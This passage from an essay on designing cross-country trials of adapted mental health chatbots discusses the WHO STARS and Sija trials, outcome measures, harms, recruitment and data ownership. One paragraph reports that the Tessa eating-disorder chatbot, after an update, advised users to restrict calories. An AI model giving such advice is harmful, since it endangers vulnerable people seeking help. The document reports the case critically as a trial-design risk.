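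*Contextualization of Mental Health Interventions in Global Mental Health* (Powell, Muller and Lough, 2023) describes a depression treatment in Uganda that used the local term *y'okwetchawa* because its meaning was similar to depression. A Ugandan scale could measure *y'okwetchawa* and a Jordanian scale could measure something else. Researchers could not compare the two scores directly, but they could use each country's scale to see whether adaptation helped there.

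A study could also let each person define the problem. In the German and Swedish trials, participants named two current problems in their daily lives and rated how much these affected them. One person might name a residence permit and another a quarrel with a brother. In Germany, the average burden fell from 15.8 to 11.3 points with Step-by-Step and from 16.3 to 12.0 without it, so this more personal measure gave the same result as the standard questionnaires. Without a comparison group, researchers would have mistaken the fall for an effect of Step-by-Step.

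Local measures can favour the adapted chatbot. If the chatbot teaches people to manage *y'okwetchawa* and the questionnaire then asks about *y'okwetchawa*, users may answer as they were taught. A separate group should write the questionnaire without seeing the adapted script, and the researchers should name their main outcome before the trial starts.

### What the STARS trials can show

WHO and its partners have completed a trial of the STARS chatbot in Jordan, and researchers in Vilnius are running another in Lithuania. The Lithuanian version, Sija, is part of ADVANCE, a European research project. Vilnius University invited people aged 18 to 25 to register by the end of November 2025 (*The launch of the Sija national initiative*, 2025). Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of a Guided Mental Health Chatbot for Youth Living in Lithuania*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 262 participants,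 five weekly calls and a comparison group that receives basic information similar to STARS's second lesson.

The main Lithuanian trial appears to have no published result yet. By May 2026 it had stopped recruiting, and ADVANCE (2026) expected its large trials to run until the end of the year. Only smaller studies have results. ADVANCE says that young people in the feasibility trial used Sija a lot and liked it, and that their anxiety, depression and stress were still lower after three months. It gives no figures and doesn't mention how the comparison group did. *Pokalbių robotu paremta programa „Sija“ stresą patiriančiam jaunimui* (Žiemienė, Dumarkaitė and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial with 80 participants but gives no results.

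The only figures come from *Pokalbių robotu paremta psichologinė programa stresą patiriančiam jaunimui*, in which Serapinė, Žiemienė and colleagues randomly assigned ten young adults to a ten-session CBT chatbot and ten to a short text. They don't name the chatbot, but the description matches Sija. Stress fell significantly from the start in the chatbot group (effect size 0.94), while the change in the other group just missed significance (p = .057). Wellbeing improved in both. The more important comparison is between the groups, and it showed no significant difference. With ten people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect was very large, about 1.25.

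The main result, when available, will show whether Sija does better than basic information among young Lithuanians who register for such a study. A second success in a different language and health system would make the Jordanian result more convincing. However, the two trials cannot show what adaptation added, because neither includes an unadapted version.

The two trials will also be poor at detecting a difference between the countries. Bryant and colleagues found an effect of 0.70 for anxiety in Jordan. Even if everyone in both trials answered the last questionnaires, a gap smaller than about 0.32 would not be statistically significant, and the gap would have to be about 0.46 to have an 80% chance of being detected. A Lithuanian effect of 0.40 would look much weaker than the Jordanian one but could differ from it by chance. A real gap might come from the wider age range, the helpers, the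 care available elsewhere or the quality of the Lithuanian version.

How WHO combines the results also matters. Elrha's *Research Snapshot* (2026) says WHO will release STARS if both trials are positive, while an earlier plan made release depend on the pooled result. Even if Sija had no effect in Lithuania, the Jordanian result would keep the pooled effect for anxiety at about 0.40 and clearly significant. Requiring success in both countries is the better rule for a tool that WHO hopes to offer worldwide.

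### What else to record

A study comparing countries should also record the following for each participant.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Language used at home and with the chatbot | Poor Luganda can look like a poor cultural fit |
| Religion, and how much it matters to the person | Belonging to a church doesn't mean wanting prayer from a chatbot |
| Income, education, gender, and rural or urban home | Countries may differ only because different people took part |
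| Own or shared phone, storage and mobile data | People may stop because they lack privacy or credit |
| Public stigma and self-stigma, before and after | The chatbot may change one and not the other |
| Friends, relatives or groups the person already confides in | A chatbot may add little to good support |
| Every call and message from a helper | Contact may matter more than adaptation |
| Model version and system prompt | A new version is partly a new treatment |
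| Harms, including exposure and conflict at home | A better average score can hide them |
| Whether a referral led to care | A correct phone number may lead nowhere |

Recording which language people use is not always enough to separate the effects of language from those of culture. In Uganda, the team could randomly assign people fluent in both English and Luganda to use one language or the other. This would change the language without changing the person's background.

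Grouping people by country or ethnicity also hides differences within each group. Nittas and colleagues cite a survey of young Hispanic people in the United States in which Cuban Americans had more positive beliefs about smoking than Mexican or Dominican Americans. A single "Hispanic" version of a stop-smoking programme might therefore suit some of these groups better than others.

Testing every characteristic for an effect would be a mistake, because some would appear to matter by chance. Subgroups also need to be large. If half the people in each group of 784 lived in the countryside, the smallest difference between countries that the study could reliably detect among them would be about 0.28. The team should choose one or two subgroups beforehand and treat the rest as ideas for later research.

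Helpers can blur the comparison between the adapted and unadapted versions. Powell and colleagues point out that people who deliver programmes often change them as problems arise and rarely record the changes, although these can strongly affect the results. If a Ugandan helper hears that a story about an American dormitory made no sense, she will probably explain it or offer another. She would be right to help, but this would change the version that was meant to stay unadapted. Researchers could record a sample of calls to measure how often this happens. They could also add a pair of groups without calls to measure how much adaptation matters when nobody can explain or replace material that doesn't make sense.

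Researchers also have to look for harms. MedPath, another registry site, lists the number of adverse events among the planned measures of the Lithuanian pilot. The helpers in the German and Swedish trials knew how to recognise such events, but only 15% and 8% of users, respectively, contacted them, so harm to the others could easily have gone unnoticed. Researchers should therefore ask every participant, including those who stopped early, whether anyone read their messages, whether the advice caused a conflict and whether they felt worse afterwards.

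A trial's entry rules can also hide harms. Veeva's *Effectiveness of a Guided Mental Health Chatbot STARS for Youth* shows that the main Lithuanian trial excludes anyone currently experiencing interpersonal violence. The exclusion is a reasonable precaution in a trial, but a public chatbot will reach these people, and they are among those most likely to be hurt by advice about family.

For each referral, a study should record whether the person called, whether someone answered in a language they spoke, whether they could afford the visit, and whether they received care. The chatbot might give equally good referrals in two countries even if only one has a clinic with room for new patients.

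### People whom online recruitment misses

Advertising on social media is cheap, but it reaches people who are already online. The Step-by-Step trials in Germany and Sweden relied mainly on advertisements, online groups and, later, Syrian influencers. The influencers raised the number of people screened from about 29 to 69 a month in Germany and from 3 to 32 in Sweden, although the Swedish rise soon faded. In both countries, at least about 92% of participants had started secondary or higher education. Women made up 70% of participants in Germany and 80% in Sweden, perhaps partly because lifestyle influencers have more female followers.

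The app had full audio for people who can't read and worked without a constant internet connection. But the trials required basic literacy in Arabic, so they couldn't show whether the audio helped people who can't read. In Lithuania, participants must have access to a device. Keyan and colleagues found that the adolescents who helped design STARS often shared a family phone, and that many had little storage or data. A trial that advertises on Instagram would probably miss many of them. If it found that phone access made no difference, this might only be because everyone in it had a good phone.

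Online recruitment can also create false differences between countries. If it reaches students in Kampala and a broad mix of people in Amman, adaptation may seem less important in Uganda because students there are used to English-language apps. Random assignment does not solve this, because it happens only after people join.

The team could recruit through clinics, markets, radio programmes and randomly chosen households as well as social media, using the same channels in both countries. It could set minimum numbers for rural residents and people who share phones, and lend phones or pay for data where necessary. Lending phones would change the conditions of use, so the team should report borrowers' results separately. People who share a phone should get the same version, since they will probably see each other's. The team would then have to randomise households instead of individuals, which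 requires a somewhat larger sample.

### If the model changes during the trial

A company may replace or withdraw a language model during a trial. Huang and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5 chatbot through Microsoft Copilot and recorded that they used the version available in October 2023, with knowledge up to September 2021. Readers can therefore see how old the model was when the paper appeared in May 2026.

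An update can also make a chatbot dangerous. Sangha and colleagues describe Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot. It reportedly gained a generative AI feature without the association's knowledge, and then gave people seeking help with eating disorders advice such as restricting calories. The association suspended it. A trial that spanned the update would have averaged the results of two different treatments, one of them harmful.

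The safest choice is an open model that the team runs on its own computers, or a version that the company promises to keep until the trial ends. If a change is unavoidable, the team should first rerun its test messages in each language, then make the change on the same day in every group and country and record the date. It should never delay an urgent safety fix to keep the trial's conditions the same.

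Randomizing people in small blocks makes such a change easier to handle. The Step-by-Step trials used blocks of two, four, six or eight people, with half of each block assigned to each group. This keeps the groups nearly equal in size before and after any given date, so a new model affects both about equally. Researchers can then report the benefit of adaptation separately for people who finished before the change and people who started after it. People who were partway through should still count in the main analysis, in their original groups.

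Both countries need to recruit at the same time. If Jordan finished before a model update and Uganda began after it, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the update. Even if both recruit at the same time, an update may change how much adaptation helps.

### Who sets the questions and holds the data

Someone has to choose the study's main outcome, which could be a lower PHQ-9 score, fewer missed days of work or less fear of being found out. Powell and colleagues note that mostly Western researchers developed the frameworks for adapting programmes in the Global South. They recommend involving local clinicians, community leaders and people who have had mental health problems in every stage.

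Sangha and colleagues distinguish three ways of taking part in research, which are being a participant, giving advice and sharing decisions. They use the word "co-design" only for the last. They cite a review of 41 studies that described designing mental health programmes with young people. More than half of the studies involved young people only to a low degree, and none to a high degree. In a study comparing countries, co-design would mean that users vote on the main outcome, who can join and when to stop the trial because of harm.

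A local board may not represent all users. Community leaders could object to questions about violence at home, even though some participants most need to be asked about it. Young people with the time and confidence to join a board may also have better phones and more supportive parents than other young people. The team could meet separately with women, young people and rural residents, and not allow any single group to remove a question about safety.

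A study needs an agreement on who owns the data before the first participant joins. A university in Amsterdam manages the data from the German and Swedish trials, and outside researchers can request access. The researchers did not publish the data because people with political agendas could use it against Syrian refugees. This is a good reason to restrict access, but it doesn't determine who should decide on requests. The committee that decides could include refugees.

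In a study of Jordan and Uganda, each country could keep its own records, run the same analysis program on them and share only the results. The number of people in each group and the averages, standard deviations and correlations of their answers are enough to compare the benefit of adaptation and to run a basic test of invariance. People in very small groups, such as the only three Christians in one Jordanian town, could still be recognisable, so each country should combine those groups with others before sharing its results.

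Conversations with a chatbot are more sensitive than questionnaires and much harder to anonymise. The agreement should say whether the company that provides the model may read the conversations or use them for training, when the team will delete them, and what happens if the police ask for them. It should also give the local researchers the right to publish an unfavourable result, even if the company or the foreign university wants to wait.
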